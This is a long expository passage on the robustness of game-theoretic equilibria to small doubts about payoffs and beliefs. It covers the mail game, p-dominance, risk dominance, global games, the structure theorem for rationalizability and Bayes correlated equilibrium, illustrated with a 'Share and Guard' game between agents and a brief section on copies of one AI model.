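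The mail game shows that joint Share is not robust when x = 3. That game has a second equilibrium, joint Guard, but a game's only equilibrium can also fail to be robust. Kajii and Morris show this with a three-agent game called cyclic matching pennies. Each agent chooses Heads, Tails or Safe and cares about the choice of one other agent. Agent 1 wants to differ from agent 3, agent 2 from agent 1, and agent 3 from agent 2. In the whole-number version used by Oyama (2023), in *Robustness to Incomplete Information*, Safe always gives a payoff of 1. Heads and Tails give 4 if the other agent chooses the opposite face, −4 if it chooses the same face and 0 if it plays Safe.

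In the only Nash equilibrium, all three agents play Safe. Suppose that agent 1 sometimes plays Heads but never Tails. Agent 2 then never plays Heads, so agent 3 never plays Tails, which leaves agent 1 with no reason to play Heads. If agent 1 sometimes plays Heads and sometimes Tails, both must give it the same average payoff, so agent 3 must play them equally often. But then that average is 0, and Safe is better. The equilibrium is also strict, because an agent that switches from Safe while the others keep playing it gets 0 instead of 1.

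Kajii and Morris overturn this equilibrium by numbering the possible states 0, 1, 2 and so on, each slightly less likely than the one before. Agent 2's payoff makes it play Tails in state 0, and agent 3's payoff makes it play Heads in states 0 and 1. All other payoffs are as in the original game. After the first few states, each agent knows only that the true state is one of three consecutive states, and these groups of three start at different points for different agents.

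Agent 1 cannot tell states 0, 1 and 2 apart. Agent 3 plays Heads in states 0 and 1, so agent 1 expects Heads with probability at least 2/3. Tails is better than Safe for agent 1 whenever that probability exceeds 5/8, so it plays Tails in all three states. Agent 2 cannot tell states 1, 2 and 3 apart, and for the same reason it plays Heads in them. Agent 3 then plays Tails in states 2, 3 and 4, and so on.

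| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | Tails | Tails | Tails | Heads | Heads | Heads | Tails |
| **Agent 2** | Tails | Heads | Heads | Heads | Tails | Tails | Tails |
| **Agent 3** | Heads | Heads | Tails | Tails | Tails | Heads | Heads |

No agent ever plays Safe, however unlikely the unusual payoffs are. As the probability of those payoffs shrinks, the agents' play approaches a probability of 1/6 for each of the six combinations in which the faces are not all the same. This gives each agent an average of 4/3, which is more than it gets from Safe. The result holds under any sufficiently small change in the original payoffs, so it doesn't depend on a tie. An analyst could find a unique strict equilibrium here, check that it survives small payoff errors, and still have no assurance that the agents play it.

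### Common p-belief and p-dominance

Whether a doubt spreads depends on how confident each agent must be in the others before it plays its part. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each agent's part in it is a best response whenever that agent expects the others to play theirs with probability at least p. The value of p may differ between agents, and the smallest value that meets this condition is the most informative. In the Share and Guard game, the smallest p is x/4 for joint Share and 1 − x/4 for joint Guard. In cyclic matching pennies, it is 3/4 for each agent, because an agent that thinks the other will play Safe with a lower probability could prefer Heads or Tails.

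Dov Monderer and Dov Samet introduced a matching measure of shared confidence in 1989. An event is common p-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end. In the mail game with x = 3, whenever A has ordinary payoffs, that fact is common 0.49-belief, because B gives it a probability of 0.4975 even after receiving no messages. It is never common 0.75-belief, however many messages arrive.

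If an equilibrium is p-dominant, the agents can play it whenever it is common p-belief that the payoffs are ordinary. Suppose every agent plays its part in those cases. In each of them, an agent assigns a probability of at least p to the others being in such a case too, and therefore to their playing their parts. Because the equilibrium is p-dominant, the agent's own part is then a best response.

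The analyst must then work out the probability that the payoffs are common p-belief. Kajii and Morris prove that if the agents' p values sum to less than 1, this probability approaches 1 as the chance of unusual payoffs approaches zero, whatever private information the agents have. A p-dominant equilibrium with such p values is therefore robust.

For two agents with the same p, the proof uses a geometric series. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the payoffs are unusual. An ordinary agent loses confidence only when its information leaves more than a 1 − p chance of an unusual case. For p = 1/4, such information must cover more than three parts unusual cases to one part ordinary ones, so an agent can lose confidence in at most a further 0.33% of cases. Because of these cases, the other agent can lose confidence in at most another 0.11%, and so on. The total, including the original 1%, is at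 most 1.5%. Each step adds at most p/(1 − p) times the probability added by the previous one. When p is 1/2, this factor equals 1, so the doubt can keep spreading without shrinking.

If two agents have the same p, the probability that the payoffs fail to be common p-belief is at most (1 − p)/(1 − 2p) times the original doubt. The next table shows this bound for joint Share with a doubt of 1%.

| x | Confidence needed to share | Multiplier | Joint Share possible in at least |
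|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 98.5% of cases |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | 2.5 | 97.5% |
| 1.9 | 0.475 | 10.5 | 89.5% |
| 1.98 | 0.495 | 50.5 | 49.5% |

Joint Share is also robust at x = 1.98, but at this level of doubt the analyst can draw much assurance only from the first few rows. Guaranteeing Joint Share in 98.5% of cases at x = 1.98 would require the doubt to be below about 0.03%.

### Risk dominance

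In the Share and Guard game, joint Share is the robust equilibrium when x is below 2, because its p values sum to x/2, which is then less than 1. Joint Guard is the robust equilibrium when x is above 2, because its p values sum to 2 − x/2, which is then less than 1. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had already proposed this comparison, called risk dominance, as a way to choose between equilibria. In a game with two agents, two actions and two strict equilibria, they multiply what each agent would lose if it alone switched actions, and choose the equilibrium with the larger product. Here the products are (4 − x)² for joint Share and x² for joint Guard, which are equal at x = 2.

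If the agents have different values of x, joint Share is risk-dominant when the two values sum to less than 4. With x = 3 for one agent and x = 0.5 for the other, joint Share is robust even though the first agent must be 75% sure that the second will choose Share. The second agent will choose Share even with little confidence that the first will, and this stops doubt from spreading.

The risk-dominant outcome can pay both agents less than the alternative. With x = 3, joint Guard is the robust prediction, even though it pays each agent 3 and joint Share pays each 4. At exactly x = 2, neither outcome is robust. Kajii and Morris show this with an equivalent coordination game, in which a tiny chance that one agent is committed to an action makes both agents always choose that action.

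An estimate of x near 2 therefore gives no firm prediction. If an analyst estimates x as 2.1 and may be off by 0.3, the robust equilibrium could be either one. At x = 2, a slight change in what the agents believe about each other can decide between the equilibria. Each would still survive payoff errors of nearly 1, so checking only whether they survive small payoff errors would not reveal the problem.

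### The same threshold from a global game

Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, derived risk dominance in a different way. In a global game, payoffs are drawn at random from a range, and each agent observes them with a small private error. Carlsson and van Damme proved that in games with two agents and two actions, repeatedly removing dominated strategies leaves only the risk-dominant choice as this error approaches zero.

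Suppose x is the same for both agents and each sees a slightly inaccurate reading of it, with independent errors that are equally likely to be positive or negative. Suppose also that each agent shares when its reading is below some cutoff and guards when it is above. An agent whose reading is exactly at the cutoff thinks the other's reading is equally likely to be higher or lower, so it gives a probability of one half to the other sharing. Sharing then has an expected payoff of 2. The agent must be indifferent at the cutoff, because it shares just below and guards just above, so the cutoff is at x = 2. This holds even if the readings are extremely accurate, because greater accuracy improves an agent's estimate of x without helping it tell which of the two readings is higher.

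The argument rules out every other strategy only if x can take extreme values at both ends. It must be possible for x to exceed 4, where an agent guards whatever the other does. An agent with a reading of about 4 then expects the other to guard with a probability of at least one half. Its expected payoff from sharing is at most 2, so it guards too. Guarding is then best for an agent with a slightly lower reading, and repeating this step extends the guarding region down to 2. Similarly, it must be possible for x to fall below 0, where an agent always shares, and the same reasoning extends the sharing region up to 2. If x could exceed 4 but never fall below 0, the argument would still rule out sharing above 2, but it would not rule out guarding at every value of x.

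Lecture slides from the University of Tokyo (2024) list such dominance regions among the assumptions of global games. The others include a connected range of possible payoffs and the condition that an agent finds higher actions more attractive when others take higher actions. The extreme payoffs can be rare, but an analyst needs some reason to think that both extremes can occur, and that the agents think so too. For Share and Guard, one extreme might be a legal penalty for disclosing data (x above 4) and the other a cost of keeping it secret that exceeds its value (x below 0).

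Global games are less decisive when there are more agents or actions. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner showed in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* that vanishing errors still leave only one prediction if agents' actions reinforce one another, but which prediction remains may depend on the exact distribution of the errors, which an analyst is unlikely to know. Carlsson and van Damme's result also covers only one kind of doubt. Kajii and Morris point out that the result shows this doubt removes the other equilibrium, but does not show that the risk-dominant equilibrium survives every other kind of doubt.

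### Unique correlated equilibria and potential games

The p-dominance condition covers only equilibria in which no agent randomises, and it becomes harder to meet as the number of agents grows. Two other conditions guarantee robustness in some of the games that p-dominance does not cover.

An equilibrium is robust if it is the game's only correlated equilibrium, because private information about payoffs can act like a mediator's private instructions. Kajii and Morris show that when agents are slightly unsure of one another's payoffs, the frequencies of joint actions in any equilibrium form an approximate correlated equilibrium of the original game. Agents with the original payoffs already respond optimally to their information, and agents with other payoffs are too rare to change the average much. If the original game has only one correlated equilibrium, the frequencies must be close to it.

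This condition covers games in which repeatedly removing inferior actions leaves one action per agent, and two-agent zero-sum games with a single Nash equilibrium. In the Share and Guard game, it covers values of x below 0 and above 4. Together, the two conditions imply that any game with two agents, two actions each and no ties has exactly one robust equilibrium. Cyclic matching pennies has a single Nash equilibrium but several correlated ones, including the limit in which Safe is never played.

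Like Harsanyi's purification theorem, this kind of robustness applies only to frequencies. Kajii and Morris construct a chain of doubts for ordinary two-agent matching pennies in which each agent always has a definite best choice, but each of the four combinations of heads and tails occurs about a quarter of the time.

The other condition uses a potential function, which assigns one number to each joint action. Whenever one agent alone changes its action, the function must change by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. The Share and Guard game has a potential function that equals 0 if both guard, −x if only one shares and 4 − 2x if both share. It is highest at joint Share when x is below 2 and at joint Guard when x is above 2, which again matches risk dominance. Takashi Ui showed in 2001 that a joint action that uniquely maximises the potential is robust in a slightly weaker sense than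 Kajii and Morris's. Potential games are also used in the theory of learning agents.

Suppose three agents play a version in which sharing pays 4 if all three share and 0 otherwise. By the p-dominance condition, joint Share is robust for x below 4/3 and joint Guard is robust for x above 8/3, but the condition doesn't identify a robust outcome between those values. The potential is 4 − 3x for joint Share and 0 for joint Guard, so joint Guard has the higher potential throughout that range and is the robust outcome there. A result in Kajii and Morris's survey gives the same threshold of 4/3. In symmetric coordination games like this one, the robust action is the best response for an agent who thinks every possible number of others choosing it is equally likely. With n agents the threshold is 4/n, so sharing among ten agents is robust only if x is below 0.4.

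In 2005 Stephen Morris and Ui extended the method to more games by using functions that assign values to sets of actions. In 2020 Oyama and Satoru Takahashi showed that in two-action games where agents' choices reinforce one another, a related condition is both necessary and sufficient for an equilibrium to be robust, so if the condition fails, the equilibrium is not robust.

All these results start from a game with known payoffs. *Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, 2026) starts from a game in which the agents are already unsure of the payoffs. In its example, two agents each choose between two actions. In one state both get 1 if they match, and in the other both get 1 if they differ. The states are equally likely and neither agent knows which is true, so every combination of actions gives each agent 1/2 on average, and every choice is an equilibrium. But adding a tiny chance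 of a third state and a chain of information like the mail game's leads to a single equilibrium, in which the agents almost always choose the right combination of actions for the state. Each gets close to 1, although neither has learned much about which state is true.

No ordinary equilibrium of the analyst's original model describes this behaviour. Morris and Ui therefore base their predictions on a kind of correlated equilibrium in which each agent's instruction, taken alone, gives it no information about the state or the other agents' types. If the game has a potential function, the set of such equilibria with the highest expected potential is robust. When agents' choices reinforce one another and a single ordinary Bayesian equilibrium maximises the potential, that equilibrium is robust. For example, they obtain the risk-dominant choices in a simplified global game that lacks the extreme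 payoffs required for Carlsson and van Damme's argument.

### When every strict equilibrium survives

A small doubt alone can't overturn a strict equilibrium. Some ordinary agent must also receive information that makes an unusual partner likely, and another must think its partner has probably received such information. This can't happen if the agents' types are independent, because an agent then learns nothing about the others from its own information. Suppose x = 3 and each agent has an independent 1% chance of being committed to guarding. Every ordinary agent then believes its partner is ordinary with probability 0.99, so all ordinary agents can share. Joint Share would remain an equilibrium for them until the doubt exceeded 25%.

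Kajii and Morris prove that all strict equilibria survive small doubts that are independent between agents. It follows from Monderer and Samet's work that strict equilibria also survive if, with high probability, the payoffs are common p-belief for p close to 1. If the number of states has a fixed limit, they survive once the doubt is small enough, although it may have to be very small. In cyclic matching pennies, Kajii and Morris can overturn the equilibrium with a doubt of 1% and a little over 200 states.

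Independence is a strong assumption. Kajii and Morris comment that it excludes any interesting question about higher-order beliefs, since no agent can infer anything from its own information about what another has learned. Firms that read the same news, buy from the same suppliers or watch the same market do not have independent information. An analyst who relies on a strict equilibrium with a high value of p therefore needs a reason to think that the agents' doubts are independent or close to common knowledge.

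Another objection is that real agents don't reason through such long chains. In the mail game, after a total of 99 messages have arrived, each agent needs about 100 steps of reasoning to conclude that it should guard. Agents that stopped after ten steps could still share in longer exchanges, and about nine in ten exchanges between agents with x = 3 would be long enough. Rubinstein and others have argued that people might behave as if payoffs were common knowledge when they are not. Kajii and Morris accept that this may sometimes happen, but see no reason to presume it. They suggest that a sensible agent with limited reasoning could choose the efficient equilibrium when someone has announced the payoffs publicly, and otherwise choose an action that is part of an equilibrium whatever the details of the agents' information. In the Share and Guard game with x = 3, such an agent would guard unless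 someone had publicly announced the payoffs.

### Copies of one model

The result for independent doubts probably does not apply to agents that run on the same AI model. A flaw in training that gives one copy unusual payoffs probably gives them to the other copies as well, so their payoffs are not independent. This is an inference from the results of Kajii and Morris, who did not study AI systems.

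Joint Share also remains an equilibrium when the agents' payoffs are perfectly correlated. Suppose it is common knowledge that two agents are copies with identical payoffs, and that each knows its own payoffs. A copy with x = 3 can then conclude that its partner has x = 3, that its partner has concluded the same about it, and so on, so the payoffs are common knowledge. This holds even if there is a small chance that both copies have x = 5, since they would both know it.

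The risk lies between these extremes, when copies have related but different information. Two copies may have different instructions, memories or further training, and may learn about these differences only through unreliable signals. For example, a security alert might occasionally instruct agent A to guard, and B might hear about alerts through a channel that sometimes fails. The mail game's argument could then apply, even though both agents run on the same model. Identical weights also don't help an agent that can't recognise its partner as a copy or doesn't know its own objective. An analyst could more confidently predict joint Share at x = 3 if the developers published both agents' instructions where each agent could see that the other had read them.

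Copies of an agent might share a common prior, but agents from different developers may not, and the bound on how far a doubt can spread depends on a common prior. In an example from Kajii and Morris, two agents with different priors are both almost certain in advance that the payoffs are ordinary, yet this is never common p-belief, even for values of p close to zero.

Oyama and Tercieux (2005), in *Robust Equilibria under Non-Common Priors*, drop the common-prior assumption altogether. They require only that each agent's prior gives high probability to the agents knowing the payoffs, knowing that they all know them, and so on up to some finite level. In almost all games, an equilibrium is then robust only if its actions are the only rationalizable ones, meaning the only ones that survive repeated removal of actions that are never a best response. (Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz's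 structure theorem leads to a similar conclusion even with a common prior, if the analyst must predict from what the agents believe at the time.) For x between 0 and 4, both Share and Guard are rationalizable, so neither joint Share nor joint Guard is robust in this sense, even when x is far from 2.

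## Predictions that assume little about what agents believe

The robustness results of Kajii and Morris assume that agents' doubts are limited, for instance because unusual payoffs are rare. An analyst who cannot justify such limits can use a weaker solution concept. Under rationalizability, each agent may expect the others to do anything that agents who reason the same way might do. Bayes correlated equilibrium assumes that the agents play an equilibrium, but allows for any information they might have about the payoffs and each other. Both concepts give less precise predictions, and in some games every action is rationalizable.

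### Rationalizable actions

An action is rationalizable if it survives repeated removal of actions that are never a best response. Suppose agent A has x = 5, agent B has x = 1, and both know this. For A, Guard yields 5 and Share yields at most 4, so the first round removes Share. B could gain from sharing only if A might share too. Once A is certain to guard, B gets 0 from Share and 1 from Guard, so the second round removes Share for B and leaves joint Guard as the only outcome.

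The elimination takes longer in Conitzer and Oesterheld's example, in which two agents undercut each other on quality, on a scale from 0 to 7. Against a partner that chooses 7, choosing 6 is better. Against a partner that chooses less than 7, matching it earns a bonus of 2 for a tie, which choosing 7 does not. An agent that is unsure of its partner can also do better than 7, by choosing the highest quality it thinks possible, or 6 if that quality is 7. The first round therefore removes 7. It removes nothing else, because each lower quality is the best choice against the quality one step above it. The second round removes 6 for the same reason that the first removed 7, and after seven rounds only 0 is left. The analyst can predict this outcome without assuming that the agents have reached an equilibrium.

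In the Share and Guard game with x between 0 and 4, the procedure removes neither action, because each is the best response to itself. Rationalizability also allows A to share while B guards, because the two agents' expectations need not match.

If the agents are unsure of the payoffs, the analyst carries out the elimination separately for each type. An action survives a round if it is a best response to some expectation that fits the type's beliefs and involves only actions that survived the previous round. The result after k rounds depends only on the first k levels of belief. The first level is what the agent believes about the payoffs, the second is what it believes about the other agent's beliefs, and so on. In the quality game, the first seven levels are enough to establish the prediction of 0, whatever the agents believe at higher levels.

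### The structure theorem

Suppose x is 3 for both agents. If this is common knowledge, both actions are rationalizable. A single mistaken belief far up the chain of beliefs about each other's beliefs is enough to make only one action rationalizable.

1. A is sure that x is 3, but thinks that B is sure x is −1. An agent with x = −1 shares whatever happens, so A expects B to share and has to share too.
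2. A is sure that x is 3 and that B is sure of it. However, A thinks that B thinks that A is sure x is −1. B would then expect A to share and would share itself, so A shares.
3. The mistake can move up another level in the same way, and then another.

After twenty steps, A's beliefs match common knowledge of x = 3 through twenty levels, but Share is A's only rationalizable action. Replacing −1 with 5 throughout makes Guard the only rationalizable action instead.

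Weinstein and Yildiz proved in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (2007) that this works far beyond Share and Guard. Their richness condition requires that, for every action of every agent, some possible payoffs make that action strictly best whatever the others do. Under this condition, for any rationalizable action of any type in a model with finitely many types, there is another type for which that action is the only rationalizable one. This second type can be chosen so that its beliefs through any given level k are within any given margin of error of the original's. The action remains the only rationalizable one after any small enough further change in the second type's beliefs.

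Their proof generalises the steps above. If an action is the only best response to some expectation about the others, a type can hold that expectation because it thinks the others' beliefs leave each of them only one rational choice. If the action only ties for best, the proof first breaks the tie by having the type put slightly more probability on payoffs that favour the action.

Although A is mistaken in the example, the theorem also holds for agents with a common prior. In another version of the electronic mail game, B's x is 3, A's x is −1 in 80% of cases and 3 in the rest, and each message has an 80% chance of getting lost. If B receives no message, the probability that A has x = −1 is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.16), or 5/6. Share is then worth at least 3.33 to B, so B shares. If A has x = 3 and receives no confirmation, the probability that its own message got lost is also 5/6, so A shares, and the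 same reasoning applies to each later message. An agent that has sent and received a total of 20 messages has 20 levels of knowledge that A's x is 3, and must share. In the earlier version, where A's x was occasionally 5 and few messages got lost, an agent with the same 20 levels of knowledge had to guard.

Most solution concepts, including Nash equilibrium and any rule for choosing between Nash equilibria, are refinements of rationalizability: they keep only some of the rationalizable outcomes. If a type has a single rationalizable action, every refinement has to select it. An analyst who uses risk dominance to predict joint Guard at x = 3 therefore has to predict Share for some agents whose beliefs are indistinguishable from those in the model. Likewise, an analyst who predicts joint Share because it has the higher payoff has to predict Guard for some such agents. Weinstein and Yildiz conclude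 that a refinement's prediction is robust to errors about beliefs if and only if it holds for every rationalizable strategy, and such a prediction follows from rationalizability alone.

They also show that types with a single rationalizable action exist arbitrarily close to every type. More information about the agents' beliefs might therefore always lead to a unique prediction, but the analyst can't know in advance what that prediction will be. The result depends on how one measures closeness between beliefs, so it does not mean that agents with several rationalizable actions are rare in practice.

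Global games seemed to offer a way to choose between equilibria, with a cutoff at x = 2 for Share and Guard. Weinstein and Yildiz use an example from Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin to show how easily the cutoff moves. Each agent sees a public reading as well as its private one. Even when the private readings are far more accurate, the public reading is a better guide to what the other agent will do. Depending on the value of the public reading, the cutoff can be anywhere between 0 and 4.

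All this applies to an analyst who observes the agents' current beliefs without knowing how they arose. An analyst who does know can often make better predictions. Suppose the analyst initially considers two cases equally likely: either the payoffs are common knowledge, or the agents learn about them through the mail exchange in which 80% of messages are lost. At least 20 messages arrive in only about two of every million billion such exchanges. So if the agents turn out to have 20 levels of knowledge, the payoffs are almost certainly common knowledge, and the analyst can reasonably apply a refinement. Developers who design the channel through which their agents learn about each other may know how the agents' beliefs arose, but an outsider who meets two unfamiliar agents usually doesn't.

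### Repeated games

The 2007 proof does not cover agents that meet repeatedly without a fixed end, because they have infinitely many possible plans. *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability in Infinite-Horizon Games* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2009) extends the result to games in which the distant future has little effect on payoffs, such as discounted repeated games, where each round counts for slightly less than the one before. If a plan is rationalizable for one type, then for any number of rounds there is a type with nearly the same beliefs whose only rationalizable course is to follow the plan for that many rounds.

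Ordinary folk theorems show that sufficiently patient agents can sustain almost any average payoffs in equilibrium, as long as each agent gets more than it could guarantee itself. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 4 per round and mutual defection pays 1, the agents could average 1.5 each or 3.9 each. Economists usually respond by looking for a refinement, a stricter definition of equilibrium that rules some of these outcomes out. Weinstein and Yildiz prove what they call an unusual folk theorem, which shows that each of these payoff pairs is, to within any chosen margin, the only rationalizable result for some beliefs close to the original ones. This remains true even if the agents have common knowledge of the discount factor and know in common that their total payoff is a discounted sum over rounds.

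The result rules out robust refinements for predictions about any finite number of rounds, such as cooperation in the first round or in the first million rounds, but it does not cover predictions about the infinite future, such as cooperation for ever.

### Limits on payoffs and on reasoning

The richness condition can be hard to accept. In an auction, some bids are bad for every bidder, and for such a bid to be strictly best, the bidders would have to consider it possible that one of them likes paying more or doesn't know the rules. Penta (2013) drops the condition in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*. He starts with a list of actions that are strictly best under some payoffs the agents consider possible. He then adds every action that is the only best response to some belief about the payoffs and the actions already listed, and repeats this until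 the list stops growing. The structure theorem still applies to any rationalizable action on the list, provided the agent can justify it by expecting the others to take only listed actions.

The list can grow quickly. In Penta's example, two agents each propose a quantity of a public good (0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1), and an authority provides the average. Both want the same quantity and never doubt the rules or each other's basic aims, but they may be unsure what the ideal quantity is. Only the proposals 0 and 1 are ever best whatever the other agent proposes, and only when the ideal is 0 or 1 respectively. But if the ideal is 1/4 and the other agent proposes 0, the best proposal is 1/2. An agent that also thinks the ideal might be 0 could settle on 1/4. A single step adds all the remaining proposals to the list. Even if it is common knowledge that the ideal is 1/2, all five proposals are rationalizable,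 not just the obvious 1/2, and each is the only rationalizable proposal for some type with nearly the same beliefs.

In Share and Guard, by contrast, it matters which payoffs the agents can rule out. If everyone knows that x is always above 0 but might exceed 4, the list contains only Guard. No chain of beliefs can make Share the only option, because guarding remains a best response to guarding. Joint Guard is an equilibrium whatever else the agents believe about x, so an analyst who always predicts it will not have to change the prediction when the description of their beliefs changes slightly. This rule is therefore a robust refinement, but it stops being one if the agents can imagine x below 0.

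Another approach is to limit the agents' reasoning. The theorem's chains can be arbitrarily long, and each agent must follow them and expect the others to do so. Heifetz and Kets (2018), in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, drop the assumption that all agents can reason without limit. They find that robust refinements then exist, and that in a class of models every strict equilibrium is robust. This is plausible in Joint Share at x = 3, because a strange belief twenty levels up should not affect an agent that expects its partner to stop reasoning well before that. To use this result, however, an analyst needs some evidence about how the agents reason and what they assume about each other's reasoning.

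In some games, higher-order beliefs have little effect on behaviour even when agents can reason without limit. *Impact of higher-order uncertainty* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) gives a stability condition under which the effect of all beliefs above level k shrinks exponentially as k grows. Suppose two pricing agents each set a price halfway between their own estimate of the ideal price and the price they expect from the other. In each agent's price, its own estimate then has a weight of 1/2, its belief about the other's estimate 1/4, the next level 1/8, and so on. All the levels above the tenth have a combined weight of 1/1,024, so if the ideal price lies between 10 and 20, those levels can change the agent's price by at most about 0.01.

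Share and Guard has no such damping, because a slight change in the expected probability of sharing can switch an agent from one action to the other. The public good game has none either, because an agent that expects the other to propose 1/4 more will propose 1/4 less. An analyst can check for damping before considering higher-order beliefs, by working out how much each agent's best action changes when its expectations of the others change slightly.

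### Agents that move in sequence

Agents that move in sequence can learn about each other from their moves. Suppose x is 3 for both agents, but before they play Share and Guard, A can end the game and take a payoff of 3.5. Forward induction treats A's decision as evidence of its plans. If A turns down 3.5, it can't be planning to guard, since that would give it only 3. B therefore expects A to share, and shares too. A can foresee this, so it continues and gets 4. Backward induction treats an unexpected move as a mistake that gives no clue to later moves. If A continues, both agents may share or both may guard, so A may instead end the game and take the 3.5.

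In *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments*, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2021) show that forward induction is fragile when agents disagree about which payoffs are possible at all and do not change their minds about this however the game unfolds. In their historical example, a sea battle in 1597, the Korean admiral Yi Sun-sin faced over 120 Japanese warships with 13 of his own in a narrow strait. The Japanese commanders did not know that the current there reverses every few hours. Yi's willingness to fight against such odds might have warned them that something was wrong, but they attacked, and lost 30 ships when the current turned.

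The same kind of blindness can make forward induction fail in the example with the payment. Suppose both agents know that x is 3, but B will believe, whatever A does, that A thinks B's x is 5. If A thought so, it would expect B to guard and would take the payment of 3.5. When A continues instead, B cannot explain the choice, so forward induction no longer restricts what B expects next, and B may guard. If A knows about B's fixed belief, A may therefore take the payment, which forward induction ruled out in the original model.

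Piermont and Zuazo-Garin give examples in which a game has a single forward-induction outcome, but arbitrarily small disagreements of this kind allow others. Backward induction is robust to such disagreements, but its predictions can be less precise because it may allow outcomes that forward induction would exclude, as it does in these examples.

Wang (2026), in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, proves that forward induction is a robust refinement if the agents agree on which payoffs are possible and only their initial beliefs about those payoffs are uncertain. An agent surprised by a move can then revise its initial beliefs and look for a possible payoff that makes sense of the move. But if almost any payoff is possible, as under the richness condition, every move makes sense under some payoff, and forward induction excludes nothing extra.

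Wang also considers agents that know the payoffs but are unsure whether their partner will see their action before choosing its own. The analyst can then robustly predict that each agent will choose either the action it would take if its partner were sure to see it and respond, or its best response to the action its partner would take if sure of being seen. In Share and Guard, both of these are Share whenever x is between 0 and 4. An agent that shares where its partner can see can count on the partner to share as well. An agent whose partner expects to be seen will also share, and the same reasoning applies at higher levels of belief. Doubts about whether actions will be seen therefore support joint Share even at x = 3, where small doubts about payoffs can rule it out. An analyst relying on robust predictions needs to know which kind of doubt the agents are likely to have.

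### Every outcome that some information could produce

An analyst may know roughly how often different payoffs occur but not what the agents know about them. *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information* (Bergemann and Morris, 2013) separates the basic game from the agents' information. The basic game consists of the actions, the payoffs in each state of the world and the probability of each state. The analyst then looks for all combinations of actions and states that could occur in equilibrium for at least one assumption about what the agents know, rather than guessing which assumption is right.

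The answer is the set of Bayes correlated equilibria. As in an ordinary correlated equilibrium, a mediator privately recommends an action to each agent, but this mediator also knows the state. Let ν(a, b, x) be the probability that the mediator recommends a to one agent and b to the other when the state is x. The recommendations must satisfy an obedience constraint for each agent, each recommended action a and each alternative a′:

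Σ ν(a, b, x) · [u(a, b, x) − u(a′, b, x)] ≥ 0

Here u is the agent's payoff, and the sum runs over all actions b of the other agent and all states x. In words, an agent that knows only its own recommendation must not gain by choosing a different action. For each state, the probabilities must also add up to that state's probability in the basic game.

These constraints apply even when there is no real mediator. *Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (Oyama, 2023) gives a short proof that they describe exactly the outcomes that some information could produce in equilibrium. In any equilibrium, each agent's action is a best response given what it knows, so it is also a best response on average over all the situations in which the agent chooses it, as obedience requires. Conversely, if a distribution satisfies the constraints, each agent's information could consist of its recommended action, and following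 the recommendations would be an equilibrium.

Suppose that in the Share and Guard game, x is the same for both agents and equally likely to be −3 or 1. Guarding might cost an agent 3 when a customer insists on open data, for example, and pay 1 otherwise. Write SS(x) for the probability that both share and the state is x, GG(x) for both guarding, GS(x) for A guarding while B shares, and SG(x) for the reverse. A follows a recommendation to guard if

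GG(1) − 3·GG(−3) − 3·GS(1) − 7·GS(−3) ≥ 0.

Each coefficient is the amount that A gains by guarding instead of sharing. When x is 1 and B shares, for example, Guard pays 1 and Share pays 4, so the coefficient is −3. A follows a recommendation to share if

3·SS(1) + 7·SS(−3) − SG(1) + 3·SG(−3) ≥ 0.

The constraints for B are the same with the roles swapped, and the four probabilities for each value of x must add up to 1/2. Because all the constraints are linear, an analyst can find the highest and lowest possible probability of any outcome with linear programming, a fast, standard method.

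The probability that both agents choose Share can be anywhere from 1/3 to 1. It is 1 if the agents know nothing about x beyond the prior. Guard then has an average payoff of −1, while Share's is at least 0, so both agents always choose Share.

The agents reach the lower end by guarding as often as possible. Joint Guard at x = 1 adds its probability to the constraint for guarding, while joint Guard at x = −3 subtracts three times its probability. If both always guard when x is 1, they add 1/2, so the probability that x is −3 and both guard can be at most 1/6. Outcomes in which only one agent guards use up more of the constraint, so they cannot reduce the lower end. The following table shows the remaining probabilities.

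| | x = −3 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both share** | 1/3 | 0 |
| **Both guard** | 1/6 | 1/2 |

A misleading forecast can produce this result. Suppose both agents see the same forecast, which favours guarding whenever x is 1 and also, wrongly, in a third of the cases where x is −3. When it favours guarding, x is 1 with probability 3/4, so the average payoff from Guard is 0. Sharing alone also yields 0, so neither agent gains by sharing if it expects the other to guard. With slightly fewer false forecasts, guarding would be strictly better, and the probability of joint Share would be just above 1/3.

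If both agents know x exactly, they share when it is −3 and may either share or guard when it is 1, so joint Share has a probability of at least 1/2. An analyst who checked only full knowledge and complete ignorance would therefore put the lower bound at 1/2 and miss the effect of partial information. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, suggest treating the analyst's problem as that of an imaginary designer who chooses the agents' information to make some outcome as likely or unlikely as possible. They point out that when agents' actions reinforce one another, the designer may want the actions to be correlated. Suppose each agent in the example received its own forecast, with independent errors at x = −3. Guarding would then be riskier, since the other agent might not have received the same forecast. Each forecast could be false in at most about 16% of the cases where x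 is −3, and joint Share would have a probability of at least 0.355.

The range can narrow if the analyst knows something about the agents' information. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, extend the concept to agents that have certain given information and perhaps more. The more information the agents are assumed to have, in a sense they define, the fewer outcomes are possible, because the agents must be willing to follow each recommendation given everything they know. For example, if the analyst learns that both agents observe x, the lower end of the range rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

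The analyst may need to know something about the agents' information to make useful predictions. Koh (2021), in *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games*, studied where McDonald's and Burger King open restaurants and found that the ranges were too wide to be informative when nothing was assumed about the chains' information.

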